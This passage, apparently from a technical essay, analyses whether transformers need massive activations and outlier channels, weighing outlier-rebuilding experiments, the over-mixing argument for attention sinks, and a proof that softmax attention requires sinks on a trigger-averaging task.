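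The outliers could reach C from D by simple copying, because C is a weighted sum of transformed copies of D and the transformation starts as the identity. That would explain why channel 22 is the largest in both. Training could have changed P to remove the outlier, but there was little pressure to do so. The network predicts the next token from each token's own vector, so a large value in C at the first token directly affects only one prediction per text. It can affect other predictions only through the small amount of C that the blocks read.

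The stronger penalty doesn't clearly show a greater need for the outlier either. If the network writes to C in fewer layers, C and its largest channel stay almost the same from layer to layer, so persistence would rise from 0.58 to 0.96 almost automatically. Fewer writes don't explain the higher start-token concentration, but the fixed-dimension ratio fell slightly at the same time.

The model with QK-normalization is evidence against the idea that a network always rebuilds a start-token outlier because the outlier is necessary. Its ratio was about as low as in C, and its largest channel was much smaller at the first token than elsewhere. However, QK-normalization may have made the outlier unnecessary. The standard model had an outlier channel rather than a start-token outlier, so C did not rebuild the same pattern.

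Nor was performance closely matched. The perplexities of the larger models ranged from 55.4 to 57.7, a difference in loss of

$$\ln\frac{57.7}{55.4} \approx 0.041$$

This is about seven times the increase that Qiu and colleagues attribute to clipping at 1,000. With one seed per configuration, the experiment could miss a considerable benefit or harm from changing the outliers. The larger models also had worse perplexity than the smaller ones, about 56 against 41. They were probably less fully trained, so size may not explain the differences between the two groups.

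Deleting the outlier from C and from D separately would be more informative. If the loss changes when the outlier is removed from D but not when it is removed from C, the copy in C has no important function. Adding gated attention to Ledger Residuals would test whether the outlier in D is there to control attention.

In other experiments too, the fact that training rebuilds an outlier is weak evidence that the outlier serves a function. When McClendon and colleagues enlarged a massive activation, training shrank it again. Training removed only about 20% of the excess from a small, randomly chosen channel, which made the effect look specific to the massive activation, but a control with 16 large channels suggested that it depended on the vector's overall size instead. Training also restored a massive activation that they had deleted, but this may just have been the quickest way to lower the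 loss again, because the other weights had adapted to it. A network trained from scratch without the massive activation might never need it.

### Do necessary sinks make outliers necessary?

Some researchers argue that transformers need attention sinks. If sinks in turn needed massive activations, then transformers would need massive activations too.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention block blends information from different tokens, and after many blocks the tokens' vectors can become too alike to be useful. Attention to a token with a very small value vector adds almost nothing, so it slows the blending. If every head gives 80% of its attention to such a token, only 20% is left to carry information between the others. A change that has to pass through three attention blocks then arrives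 with a weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.008, per head along any one route. (Information also travels along the residual stream, but that route does not mix tokens.)

To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they left out the start-of-text token, which normally acts as the sink. They also examined an attention head that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. Because that token has the smallest value vector, the head does almost nothing when the previous token is not an apostrophe.

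The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found both, and about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B had strong sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result for text length. When they computed the training loss on the first 256, 1,024 or 4,096 positions, the share of heads with a sink was 42.1%, 46.3% and 46.0%, respectively. When they used only positions 2,048 to 6,144, the share fell to 5.8%, and perplexity was 10.0, better than the standard 10.1. Long texts therefore don't seem to require a strong sink on one token in most heads, though the model may have spread its spare attention over several tokens.

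The over-mixing argument also concerns attention weights, not the size of activations. Anything that limits mixing would serve the same purpose, including a gate that reduces a head's output. Like the Llama 3 deletion, the Gemma experiment shows what an already trained model depends on, which doesn't establish what a model trained another way would need.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a stronger result for a simple task. Each sequence begins with a start token that carries no content. The other tokens contain random numbers, and one of them is a trigger. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero.

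With one softmax attention layer, the worst error can approach zero only if, with probability close to one, nearly all the attention at every non-trigger position goes to the start token. The weights must sum to one, so any remaining attention goes to tokens with content. The output at these positions must be zero, so the network would have to erase that content when it computes the values, but the same values must also produce the correct average at the trigger.

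For networks with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained network with four layers and four heads per layer, one head had no sink, although others did. ReLU attention weights need not sum to one, and Ran-Milo constructs a network with ReLU attention that solves the task perfectly and gives the start token no attention. Trained ReLU models also formed no sinks.

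The proof covers attention layers without feed-forward blocks or normalization, and it assumes an error close to zero on an artificial task. A language model might not need an error that low. But the task resembles what the apostrophe head does, so softmax models plausibly need sinks for some of their work. Ran-Milo expects methods that suppress sinks while keeping the softmax to have limited success on such tasks, and recommends gates or attention without normalized weights.

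None of this requires a large activation. The start token in the task is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and no number in the input needs to be larger than 1. The sink needs a higher attention score than the other tokens, such as the lead of 9.1 that gave one token 90% of the attention among 1,000. In a head with 128 dimensions, attention divides the dot product of query and key by √128, or about 11.3, so the dot product has to be about 103 higher. If the dot products with the other keys are zero, a query and a key whose 128 entries are all about 0.9 are enough. The softmax does not require a few huge values, though training may reach this score more easily with them.

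Some models keep attention sinks without massive activations, so sinks don't require them. The case for needing outlier channels is even weaker, since GPT-OSS has them without any sinks on its real tokens. A proof that transformers need outliers would have to show that no network with moderate activations can reach the same loss, which a proof about attention weights alone cannot do.
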